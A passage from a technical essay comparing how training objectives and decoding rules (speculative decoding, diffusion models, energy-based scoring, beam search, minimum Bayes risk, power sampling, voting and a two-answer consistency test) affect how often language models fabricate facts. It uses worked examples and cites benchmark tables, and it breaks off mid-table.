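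Sampling needs a different rule, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023. Let p be the main head's probability for a drafted token and q the drafting head's. The program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose p exceeds their q, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the main head gives "Mia" a probability of 0.6 and "Robin" 0.4, while the drafting head gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The program drafts "Mia" in 90 per cent of runs and accepts two thirds of those drafts, so it writes "Mia" in 60 per cent of all runs. In another 30 per cent, it rejects "Mia" and writes "Robin" instead. Adding the 10 per cent in which it drafted "Robin" brings the total for "Robin" to 40 per cent, so both names appear as often as they would if the main head were used alone.

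Speculative decoding therefore leaves the rate of fabrication as it was. Gloeckle and colleagues' model wrote ordinary text 2.7 times as fast with it and code 3.0 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80 to 90 per cent of drafts for the second token, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. A high acceptance rate only means that the two predictions agree, which they may also do on a false name. (A system that also accepted near misses would lose the guarantee, and its error rate could go either way.)

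### Writing in parallel

The extra heads can directly cause fabrication if the program uses their tokens without checking them. Suppose a model is asked to name a European capital and its country, and gives "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" a probability of 0.5 each. The head for the city gives "Paris" and "Rome" 0.5 each, and the head for the country gives "France" and "Italy" 0.5 each. If the program samples from the two heads independently, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Half of the answers will then be "Paris, Italy" or "Rome, France" on average, even though the model gives these zero probability as complete answers.

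Taking the most probable token at each position doesn't always help. If the answers are "Paris, France" with probability 0.4, "Rome, Italy" with 0.3 and "Milan, Italy" with 0.3, the most probable city is Paris and the most probable country is Italy, so the model writes "Paris, Italy".

Each head's probabilities are correct in these examples, so the error comes from how the decoder combines them. An ordinary autoregressive model avoids this error because it conditions the country on the city it has already generated. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, observe that multi-token methods typically treat the predicted tokens as independent given the prefix, which is a poor approximation over long stretches. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) makes the same criticism of parallel heads and credits DeepSeek's sequential modules with preserving the dependence between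 tokens.

How many errors parallel writing adds depends on what the model has learned. If the model gives the right answer, "Paris, France", a probability of 0.98 and "Rome, Italy" 0.02, choosing the city and the country independently raises the error rate from 2 to about 4 per cent. If it has learned nothing about a person's birthday, parallel writing makes almost no difference, because nearly every combination of month and day is wrong anyway. Parallel writing adds the most errors when several answers would all have been true, as with the capitals.

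### Path-finding

Much of the interest in these methods comes from a planning failure, and improving factual accuracy wasn't the main reason for developing them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated the failure in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, using a simple kind of graph in which several separate paths lead away from one start node. The prompt lists every link in the graph, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one path. The model has to write out the nodes that lead from the start to the goal.

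Suppose two paths leave the same start. One runs through 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 5, the other runs through 6, 7, 8 and 9 to 10, and the goal is 5. Only the first step is hard, because choosing 1 over 6 requires tracing the links back from 5. After that, the model can look up each node from the one before it.

During training, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, which is called teacher forcing. It soon learns to predict every node after the first by looking up the next link. That shortcut leaves very little training signal for learning the first step. When the model later has to write a path itself, it can only guess the first step, and with two paths it will be right about half the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the same mechanism affects other tasks that require looking ahead, such as writing stories.

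This is good evidence that the order of writing can damage the learned distribution. If the model wrote the path backwards from the goal, every step would be an easy lookup. But the prompt contains all the information the model needs, so the experiment tests planning rather than recall of facts.

Multi-token prediction doesn't necessarily fix the failure. Mahajan and colleagues trained small models on graphs with two paths. An ordinary model and one that also predicted the token after next both reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs but failed on new ones. Adding prediction heads helped somewhat, but a model with four extra heads still couldn't solve graphs with paths of length eight.

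*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to open-ended tasks, such as finding new connections in an abstract network of facts or constructing new patterns. It found that next-token learning memorised too much, while diffusion models and a form of multi-token training gave more diverse and original output. That helps in a test of creativity but may hurt on questions of fact. A model needs memorised details to answer those questions, and by Das and Srivastava's argument, new statements about arbitrary facts are almost always false.

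### Predicting a summary of what follows

Adding a head for every future token soon becomes impractical, and most of the exact words to come are unpredictable anyway. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists several alternatives, in which the model predicts the order of future tokens, a concept that covers several tokens, or a compressed summary. Mahajan and colleagues developed the summary approach. In their simpler version, one extra head predicts which tokens will occur in the coming text, regardless of position. The model with this head solved both sizes of the path-finding task perfectly, because the head has to predict the nodes along the whole path.

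The other version uses a second language model that reads text from right to left. The extra head is trained to predict this model's internal representation of everything that follows, so the main model learns to anticipate what a reader of the rest of the text would find relevant. Training the second model roughly doubles the total computation.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the reversed-model method on a task a little closer to recall. The model had to write groups of related nodes, with their common parent at the end of each group, and could learn which nodes belonged together only from its training sequences. Looking ahead helped the model learn these relationships in fewer training steps than next-token training, but all the methods eventually produced consistent output.

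They also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with up to 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming.

| Test | Next token | Parallel heads | DeepSeek's method | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier (ARC-Easy) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| School science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
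| Word problems (GSM8K) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |

The summaries improved results on most of these tests, though not on word problems. The science questions require some knowledge, but they are multiple choice, so a model never has to produce a name or date from memory or decide whether to abstain. None of the main tests measures recall of facts about particular people, places or works. The gains could therefore come from better planning, better general knowledge or both, and they don't show whether the summaries affect fabrication.

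In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues train a model to look ahead in its own internal states. They object that an ordinary model must commit to one token at every step and spends the same computation on easy and hard tokens. Any improvement from such a method needs careful interpretation. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), a model that could consult possible continuations outperformed larger ordinary transformers on several tasks, but the paper acknowledges that for some of them the benefit may have come from the extra computation and not from the continuations. Extra computation may also help a model retrieve a fact it has stored poorly.

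### Filling in masks

Unlike the methods described so far, masked diffusion models do not write from left to right. In training, a program hides a random selection of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the rest. The selection can range from one token to the whole text. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this range puts these models between methods that predict one missing item from all the others and the first step of an autoregressive model, which has no other tokens to predict from.

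To write an answer, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. It predicts every masked position, and the decoder keeps the predictions in which the model is most confident. The model then uses the new tokens to predict the remaining positions again, and the process repeats until no masks are left. It may fill in a year near the end of a sentence before the name at the beginning.

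The number of passes matters because of the Paris and Rome problem. A decoder that fills both positions in the same pass may produce a mismatched pair, whereas if it fills one position per pass, the model can take "Paris" into account when it predicts the country. Even then, Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate applies under plain sampling.

Training in many orders might improve recall, because a model that learns to fill in either end of a sentence gets practice in both directions. Berglund and colleagues found that an autoregressive model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model that has read who wrote an obscure book may be unable to say what that author wrote.

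### Diffusion models on factual questions

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of similar design and size, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights, so those two models began with the same stored facts. All four were base models. The autoregressive models used greedy decoding. The diffusion models also generated text without random sampling, using as many passes as there were tokens.

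The researchers adapted tests from HalluLens. One had 5,000 questions about facts from Wikipedia, and another asked about 2,000 invented names of species and medicines. The table shows percentages. The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting refusals and right answers, so it is approximate.

| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Treated an invented name as real |
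|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 10.3 | 61 | 85.9 | 73.4 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 21.4 | 3.9 | 75 | 95.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 9.1 | 73 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 27.0 | 6.0 | 67 | 92.5 | 98.5 |

Guo and Tan conclude that current diffusion models are more prone to hallucination. When they answered, LLaDA and Dream were wrong more often than their respective counterparts, Llama and Qwen. But Dream refused more of the Wikipedia questions than Qwen, so it gave about 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. In long answers, 27.1 per cent of LLaDA's claims were supported, compared with 40.8 per cent of Llama's. For Dream and Qwen, the figures were 34.5 and 37.6 per cent.

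The smaller gap, between Dream and Qwen, is more informative, because LLaDA and Llama learned from different training text. The comparison is still imperfect, because turning Qwen into Dream, a diffusion model, required further training. That training may have overwritten some of Qwen's facts, as fine-tuning did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Guo and Tan acknowledge that the conversion changes what the model knows, and that they made the diffusion models fill longer stretches of text than their training had prepared them for.

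Some of the extra errors also weren't fabrications in the usual sense, and a reader would notice most of them. Guo and Tan examined 200 faulty outputs from the diffusion models and found that many had collapsed into empty or nonsensical fragments (60 per cent for LLaDA and 44 per cent for Dream). Many suddenly switched to an unrelated subject, such as a programming lesson (38 per cent for LLaDA and 58 per cent for Dream), and some did both.

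### Commitment without a fixed direction

Diffusion models process the whole answer on every pass, but the standard decoder never changes a token once it has filled it in, even if tokens added later make it implausible. Guo and Tan argue that early mistakes therefore become entrenched, much as they do in an autoregressive model. They describe cases in which the model filled in a stray number or programming term near the end of the answer, then wrote text that led up to it.

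If that reading is right, commitment depends on whether a model can revise its text, not on the direction in which it writes. But Guo and Tan inferred the mechanism from finished outputs. They could have tested it by planting or removing an early token, as other researchers did with autoregressive models. They left newer diffusion methods, which can mask a doubtful token again or edit it, for future work. Even a model that can revise needs some basis for choosing the true token. The mismatch in "Paris, Italy" may provide one, but a false birthday can be consistent with the rest of a biography.

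Guo and Tan also varied the number of passes for answers of up to 1,024 tokens. With 128 passes, the decoder fills about eight positions at a time, and with 1,024 it fills about one. LLaDA's score, which combines the accuracy and coverage of its claims, stayed at about 0.27 throughout. If mismatched pairs had caused most of its errors, more passes should have helped. Dream improved steadily with more passes. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to the order of filling, because LLaDA worked mostly from left to right and Dream didn't, but the models also differ in their training.

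Among models with post-training, the results were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive model Ling-mini-2.0, was wrong in 89.9 per cent of its answers to the Wikipedia questions, compared with 90.6 per cent for Ling. It treated only 39 per cent of the invented names as real, while Ling treated 80 per cent as real. However, nearly half of its refusals began with the same phrase, so it may have learned a habit of refusing rather than a better way to tell real names from invented ones. In the long answers from Dream's assistant version, 95 per cent of the claims were supported, but it made only 23 claims in response to 250 prompts, while Qwen's made 13,281. Differences in post-training can easily be larger than any effect of the writing order.

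### Scoring a whole text

LeCun's proposed alternative to next-token prediction relies on an energy-based model. Such a model gives each complete text a single score for how well it fits the prompt. To turn the scores R into probabilities, we raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total for all possible texts:

p(text) = exp(R(text)) / Σ exp(R(any text))

Energy-based models are hard to train and to sample from because the denominator is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of just ten tokens.

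It's natural to think that a model which scores whole texts can look ahead and one that predicts the next token can't. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two can represent exactly the same distributions. Suppose an energy-based model gives three complete dates the weights 1 for March 3, 1 for March 9 and 3 for October 12. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The matching autoregressive model gives "March" 0.4 and "October" 0.6, then divides "March" equally between the two days. In general, the score it needs for a token is

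q(token) = r(token) + log(total weight of all continuations)

where r is the part of the whole-text score that belongs to that token. The second term contains the lookahead. To give "March" the right probability, the model has to take account of every date that begins with March.

Blondel and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum loss when trained on the same texts, if each can represent any function. Under these conditions, teacher forcing is an optimal way to train. They conclude that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found comes from the difficulty of reaching that minimum, not from the next-token objective itself. The two findings are compatible because a model can fail to learn a first step that it could represent.

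In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. An energy-based model can read the whole text in both directions before scoring it, while an autoregressive model must estimate the value of all possible endings from the prefix alone. If its token scores are off by at most 0.001, Blondel and colleagues' bound on the divergence between the two distributions is 0.002 times the number of tokens, or 1 for a text of 500 tokens. They confirmed in experiments that the two losses converge, but used tiny models and artificial data so that they could calculate the total exactly.

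An energy-based model that learned the same distribution would fabricate just as often under plain sampling. To fabricate less often, its score would have to measure something other than resemblance to human writing, such as whether the text is true or whether the model abstains.

Ordinary post-training can already use such a score. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal model is an energy-based model whose probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward) and rescaled. Suppose a base model guesses a birthday 90 per cent of the time and abstains 10 per cent of the time. If the reward is −3 for a wrong date and 0 for abstaining, the ideal model abstains about 69 per cent of the time (ignoring the rare lucky guess). An autoregressive model can learn to do this while still writing one token at a time.

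Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, have a model generate whole sequences and train it to match the statistics of real ones. They report that this matches the accuracy of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and improves how well the model predicts text. It also trains the model on prefixes it generated, which could reduce errors that build up as it writes. But matching the statistics of real text more closely doesn't by itself lower Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate.

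Energy-based transformers still write from left to right, using a score to refine each next token over several steps. According to *Transformers Energized*, they needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary transformers to predict text equally well. The score can also be used to check a finished prediction, but it measures how well a token fits its context. Gayle Forman's name fits a sentence about the author of a romantic novel very well, even if someone else wrote the novel.

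### An experiment that would isolate the writing order

Neither the diffusion comparisons nor the energy-based work cleanly measures how much fabrication left-to-right writing adds. Researchers could measure it by training several networks of the same size from scratch on identical text. They could use invented biographies like those of Zucchet and colleagues, because they would then know every fact and control how often each one appears. Some people would be absent from the data, some would appear once and others many times. Some documents would include statements that a detail is unknown, so that every model could learn to abstain.

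One network would learn to predict the next token, a second to predict the next token and several later ones, and a third to fill in masked tokens. Each would train until it stopped improving, since some methods may need more passes over the data. The researchers would then ask all three for the same details under plain sampling, with the masked model filling one position at a time, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

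For people absent from the data, all three networks should get nearly every specific answer wrong, so their error rates could differ only because some networks abstain more often. A difference for people who appear many times would mean that the training method affects recall. Asking each question in both directions would show whether the reversal curse explains that difference. The researchers could then let the masked model fill several positions per pass to measure how many errors come from mismatched pairs, and let it revise earlier tokens in long biographies to measure how many come from being committed to those tokens.

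## Decoding that chooses among whole answers

Changing the order in which a model writes requires new training, but developers can also keep an ordinary autoregressive model and change how they choose its answer. In sequence-level decoding, a program scores complete answers and compares them, so the chosen answer need not begin with the most likely first word. This could have prevented GPT-3.5's error about the actress born on 19 June 1972, because the right name was the most common answer among its samples.

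### An unknown birthday

Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 equally among 365 dates, so each date has a probability of 0.0026. The model writes the month first. A month with 31 days has a probability of 31 × 0.0026, or about 0.08, while the "I" that begins "I don't know" has only 0.05. Greedy decoding therefore writes a month, has to follow it with a day, and gets the date wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

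The most probable whole answer is "I don't know", which is 19 times as probable as any single date. In this case the token-level rule does cause the fabrication, because the same model would abstain if the decoder compared whole answers. Greedy decoding would also abstain if the model wrote the day before the month, because each day number would have a probability of at most 12 × 0.0026, or about 0.03, which is less than the probability of starting with "I".

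The result depends on the learned distribution. If the model had learned no abstentions, all 365 dates would tie for the mode, and any choice among them would be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time. If one false date had a probability of 0.30, it would be the mode, and a decoder that always returned the mode would be wrong every time. Even a probability slightly above 0.05 would be enough for a false date to replace the abstention as the mode.

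The mode also depends on wording, because it is a single string. A model might split its 0.05 equally among 20 phrases, such as "I'm not sure" and "I have no record of that". Each phrase would then have a probability of 0.0025, slightly less than that of a date.

### Beam search and the empty translation

Searching for the mode means finding

y* = argmax p(y)

the complete answer y with the highest probability. There are far too many possible answers to list, so programs usually approximate the mode with beam search. The program keeps the n most probable prefixes, extends each by every possible token and keeps the n best results, until the best one is a complete answer. With n = 1, this is greedy decoding. In the birthday example all 12 months rank above "I", so a beam of 12 or fewer discards the abstention at the first step. A beam of 13 keeps it, and once the days are added no date comes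 close.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute a translation model's mode, its most probable translation of a sentence. A prefix can only become less probable as it grows, so their program drops any prefix that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. Beam search with n = 10 failed to find the mode for 57.7 per cent of the sentences but still scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Exact search scored 2.1, because the mode was an empty translation for 51.8 per cent of the sentences.

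Beam search therefore worked well partly because it failed to find the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne treat this as a fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem at least partly to searching for the mode. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence in six translation tasks. On text like the training data, only 7 to 29 per cent of sentences had an empty translation among their samples, and for those sentences it appeared about once in 1,000 draws. An empty translation could still be the mode, because the model spread its probability over so many reasonable translations that each was even less likely. The samples also matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search's output did.

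Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode. In their example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a fraction of the training examples has been replaced by one of ten bad outputs. A bad output becomes the mode once that fraction exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Noise can also leave the mode better than a typical sample. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, the mode has no misspellings, while a sample has ten on average and is free of them about once in 38,000 draws.

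Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of three 7-billion-parameter models for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of the instructions in the base model, LLaMA, and for 16 and 7.7 per cent in two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

That last finding is encouraging for short factual questions, but mode search picks the helpful "I don't know" for the same reason it picks the empty translation. A fixed phrase with a small probability can still be more likely than any one of the many alternatives that share the rest. There may be many alternatives because the model lacks the information, or because the question has many good answers. Suppose a model has learned Einstein's life well and would refuse to write his biography only once in 1,000 attempts. If it could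 word the biography in a million equally likely ways, the refusal would be the mode by a factor of about 1,000, and mode search would return it even though the model could have written the biography.

Yoshida and colleagues propose searching for the most probable answer that has a chosen property, such as an exact length. This produced fluent translations, but a similar condition could bring back the false birthday, because the decoder can no longer abstain if the answer must contain a date.

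### The answer most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for a consensus instead of a single probable string. The program draws S answers by plain sampling and chooses the candidate h with the highest average similarity to them:

h* = argmax (1/S) × Σ u(yₛ, h)

Here u is the utility, a measure of how well h matches the sampled answer yₛ. Eikema and Aziz point out that the method becomes mode search if u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If u instead gives partial credit for similarity, an empty translation scores badly because it resembles nothing else in the sample.

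Eikema and Aziz tested this with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, a measure of similarity between translations, as the utility. On new test text, the average METEOR score was 28.8 for minimum Bayes risk, 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. The comparison somewhat favours minimum Bayes risk, because it chose translations using METEOR, the same measure used to grade them.

The best evidence on fabricated translations comes from Müller and Sennrich's *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on computing manuals, law, subtitles and the Koran. Models often translate such unfamiliar text into fluent sentences unrelated to the source. With 100 samples, minimum Bayes risk decoding produced fewer of these than beam search or plain sampling, and it gave better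 translations than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar fields.

Müller and Sennrich explain that an invented translation may be fairly probable but usually differs from the other probable ones. They found the same pattern with another fault, copying the source instead of translating it. When about 10 per cent of the training examples were untranslated copies, beam search copied the source about half the time, and minimum Bayes risk decoding did so less than a tenth of the time.

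They counted a translation as hallucinated only if it shared almost no character sequences with the human version, so an otherwise good translation with one wrong date would not count. The source sentence also makes translation samples more likely to have the right meaning, whereas a model guessing an unknown birthday has nothing comparable to guide it towards the right date.

False birthdays also resemble each other more than they resemble an abstention. Suppose the utility gives half a point for the same month and half a point for the same day of the month, while "I don't know" scores one point against another "I don't know" and zero against any birthday. In the first birthday example, 3 March has an average utility of 0.056 and "I don't know" has 0.05. The gap would be much larger with full sentences, since every false answer might begin "She was born on". Minimum Bayes risk would then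 reject the abstention for the same reason it rejects an empty translation.

The method also picks up the biases of its utility function. Müller and Sennrich found that it still overused common words and underused rare ones, because a rare word matches few of the samples. That could be a drawback for questions whose answer is an unusual name.

### Sharpening whole answers

Mode search returns one answer every time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep some randomness but favour probable answers, by sampling from

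p_α(y) = p(y)^α ÷ Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. At α = 1 this is plain sampling, and as α grows it approaches mode search.

It looks like sampling at a temperature of 1/α, which also raises probabilities to the power α. But temperature works on one token at a time, and Karan and Du prove that the two methods differ. The relative weight each one gives to a possible next token is

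- sharpened whole answers: Σ p(y)^α
- low temperature: (Σ p(y))^α

with both sums over all the answers that begin with the text so far and that token. The first method raises each complete answer to the power α before adding, so one strong continuation counts for more than many weak ones. The second adds first and can't tell the two apart.

In the earlier example, "March" had a probability of 0.2, spread thinly over its days, and "October" had 0.15, half of it on the 12th. With α = 2, low temperature gives "March" a weight of 0.2² = 0.04 and "October" 0.0225. Sharpening whole answers gives "March" about 0.0013 and "October" 0.0058, if probability is spread evenly over the days in March and over the other days in October. "March" is therefore more likely than "October" at low temperature but less likely when whole answers are sharpened.

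In the unknown birthday example, if "I don't know" starts at 5 per cent, sharpening with α = 4 raises it to 99.7 per cent. A temperature of 1/4 instead lowers it from 5 to 1.3 per cent, because the months become more likely at the first token. But if a false date starts at 30 per cent, sharpening raises that date to 99.9 per cent.

No program can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with a method called Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

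min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] ÷ [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Repeated often enough, this produces answers with the sharpened probabilities. For long answers the program works in blocks, and with Karan and Du's settings it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The method only works if it rewrites the answer often enough. Karan and Du's main tests used ten rewrites per block, each drawn at a temperature of 1/4. In the birthday example, a draft at that temperature would be "I don't know" only 1.3 per cent of the time, so the first draft and ten rewrites would include it in at most about 13 per cent of runs. The exact method would nearly always abstain, but the practical version would usually still name a date.

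The method did well on reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained for mathematics, solved on the first attempt.

| Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
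| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Sharpening required no new training, so the base model already gave many correct solutions a reasonable probability. Low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain, and considering the whole answer adds 4 to 6 points. Karan and Du's tests don't measure recall of names or dates. A wrong step in a proof often makes the rest of the solution less probable, but a false birthday doesn't make the next sentence less fluent.

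Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses low-temperature sampling to build an approximation, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on tokens where the model is uncertain.

### Adding a scorer

In best-of-n decoding, the program samples n answers and returns the one that a scorer r rates highest for the prompt x:

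y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

The right answer has to be among the candidates. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The invented model gave Nicholas Sparks a probability of 0.2 for the novel behind *The Best of Me*, so ten samples would include him 89 per cent of the time. Ten samples would include the unknown birthday less than 3 per cent of the time, but 1,000 would include it 93 per cent of the time.

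A perfect scorer could then pick out the true birthday, but only because it already contained that information. The model would have supplied little more than a list of dates. A slightly imperfect scorer that mistook one wrong date in a hundred for the right one would accept about three false dates among the 1,000 samples, along with the true one.

The errors that best-of-n can fix therefore depend on where the scorer gets its information. A probe on the model's own activations can only bring out knowledge already in the weights. The probe Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues built raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. A scorer that can search the web brings in facts the model never learned. A scorer trained on human preferences may favour a confidently stated date over an abstention, in which case choosing among more samples won't help.

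A scorer with outside information can choose better translations. When Eikema and Aziz had a program choose among 30 samples by comparing them with the human translation, the average METEOR score on new test text was 32.0, compared with 28.8 for minimum Bayes risk, which chooses by consensus. The samples included better translations that minimum Bayes risk didn't choose. In ordinary use, though, there is no human translation to compare the samples with.

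In summarisation, candidate summaries can be checked against the source document. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) compares minimum Bayes risk with reranking by programs that score summaries for factual accuracy. In one setting, summaries from the model BART scored 85.5 on an automatic measure of factuality without reranking, 86.5 with minimum Bayes risk and 88.0 with reranking by FENICE, one of the scoring programs. In another setting, where BART's summaries already scored 90.7, reranking with FENICE did not improve the score.

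Developers can also combine a scorer with sharpening. *Sample Where You Struggle* describes one such method and objects that it suits only tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, but usually not for questions about private people.

### Voting and the two-answer test

Majority voting needs no scorer. The program samples n answers, ignores differences in wording and returns the most common one:

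a* = argmax (number of samples whose answer is a)

Voting among sampled answers approximates the most probable answer rather than the most probable string, so it doesn't matter if a model has 20 ways to say "I don't know". In the sotorasib example, where the truth has a probability of 0.6 and a single rival has 0.4, one sample is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote among 11 samples 75 per cent, and a vote among 101 samples 98 per cent. In the film example, the false answer, Gayle Forman, has a probability of 0.5 and Sparks has 0.2, so adding votes makes the false answer more certain to win.

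For an unknown birthday, voting needs many draws to reliably select "I don't know". In 20 draws, the model writes "I don't know" once on average and gives a date about 19 times. There is a 38 per cent chance that at least two of 19 random dates match, so a false date can easily win with two votes. After 1,000 draws, "I don't know" has about 50 votes and a typical date has two or three.

A program can avoid this problem by abstaining unless the votes agree strongly enough. The smallest version needs only two answers. If they match, the program returns the answer, and otherwise it writes "I don't know". An answer with probability p then gets through with probability p². (If the program drew two new answers after each mismatch instead of abstaining, it would be sampling from Karan and Du's distribution with α = 2.)

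The table applies these rules to the three versions of the birthday example. It gives the percentage of runs that end in a false date, averaged over the possible true dates. The figures for sharpening assume exact sampling.

| Rule | "I don't know" at 0.05 | No abstentions learned | One false date at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 94.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
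| Temperature of 1/4 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Mode search | 0.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sharpened answers, α = 4 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Two-answer test | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.1 |

The two-answer test works even when the model hasn't learned to abstain, because the program supplies the "I don't know". It also reduces the damage from a false date with a probability of 0.30, but it would do little against one with a probability of 0.99, which would get through 98 per cent of the time.

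Kalai and colleagues tried this test on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in their 2026 *Nature* article. Each of four large models answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The table gives percentages before and after the test. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

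| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Three of the models gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers, with no change to their weights. GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 7 right ones, while Gemini avoided 19 and lost 10. The lost right answers were ones the model gave only some of the time. A test that counts only right answers would rate all four models worse after the change in decoding, which is Kalai and colleagues' main point about scoring.

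Claude kept two thirds of its wrong answers. It had already abstained on a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been the ones it was most certain of. It may also have judged consistency more leniently than the other models did, and the published scores don't separate the two explanations. In all four models, the test can't catch a false answer that comes out the same both times, a weakness it shares with semantic entropy.

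In a variant of the experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the models that errors carried no penalty, and each model picked the better of its two answers when they conflicted instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose from 71 to 73 per cent for Gemini, from 50 to 51 for GPT-5, from 49 to 51 for Grok and from 46 to 47 for Claude, so little of the gain came from finding true answers. Disagreement was much more useful as a reason to abstain, because the models could seldom tell which of two conflicting answers was true, at least when they had only two to compare.

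### Voting on the claims in a long answer

Two biographies of the same person almost never match as a whole, so voting on long answers has to be done on smaller pieces. A program can sample several drafts, split them into claims and keep the claims that enough drafts support.

Suppose a decoding method draws ten drafts of a biography and keeps every claim that appears in at least five. A claim with a 70 per cent chance of appearing in each draft survives 95 per cent of the time. An invented detail with a 5 per cent chance survives less than once in 10,000 attempts. But a minor true fact with a 30 per cent chance survives only 15 per cent of the time, and a misconception with a 70 per cent chance survives as often as a true claim with the same chance. The final biography is shorter and keeps mainly what the model says most often.

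A draft may leave out a fact for lack of space, so an omission isn't always evidence against a claim. The program could instead ask the model about each claim separately. That would also remove the influence of the surrounding text, which mattered for GPT-4, since it rejected most of its own false justifications when asked about them in a new session.

Combining claims from different drafts could bring back mismatches like "Paris, Italy". If one draft describes a lawyer and another a doctor, the combined answer might include claims from both careers. Keeping only claims that appear in more than half the drafts limits this, because any two such claims must appear together in at least one draft. With a lower threshold, two of the kept claims may never have appeared together.

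Spataru and colleagues used a program close to such a vote to choose Llama 2's sentences, but nearly half the claims in the resulting text were still false. The program had to keep one of five candidates for each sentence, which can't help much when all five contain a fabrication. A vote that could drop the sentence might have removed more false claims, though the text would have been shorter.

### What each rule can repair

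A decoder can recover a true answer that the model already favours, abstain, or use outside information from a scorer. The table separates these effects, assuming the decoder has enough samples or search time to apply each rule properly.

| Rule | What it can add | Falsehoods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Recovers some probable answers that greedy decoding misses | False answers whose better rivals start with an unlikely token, and false answers with no better rival |
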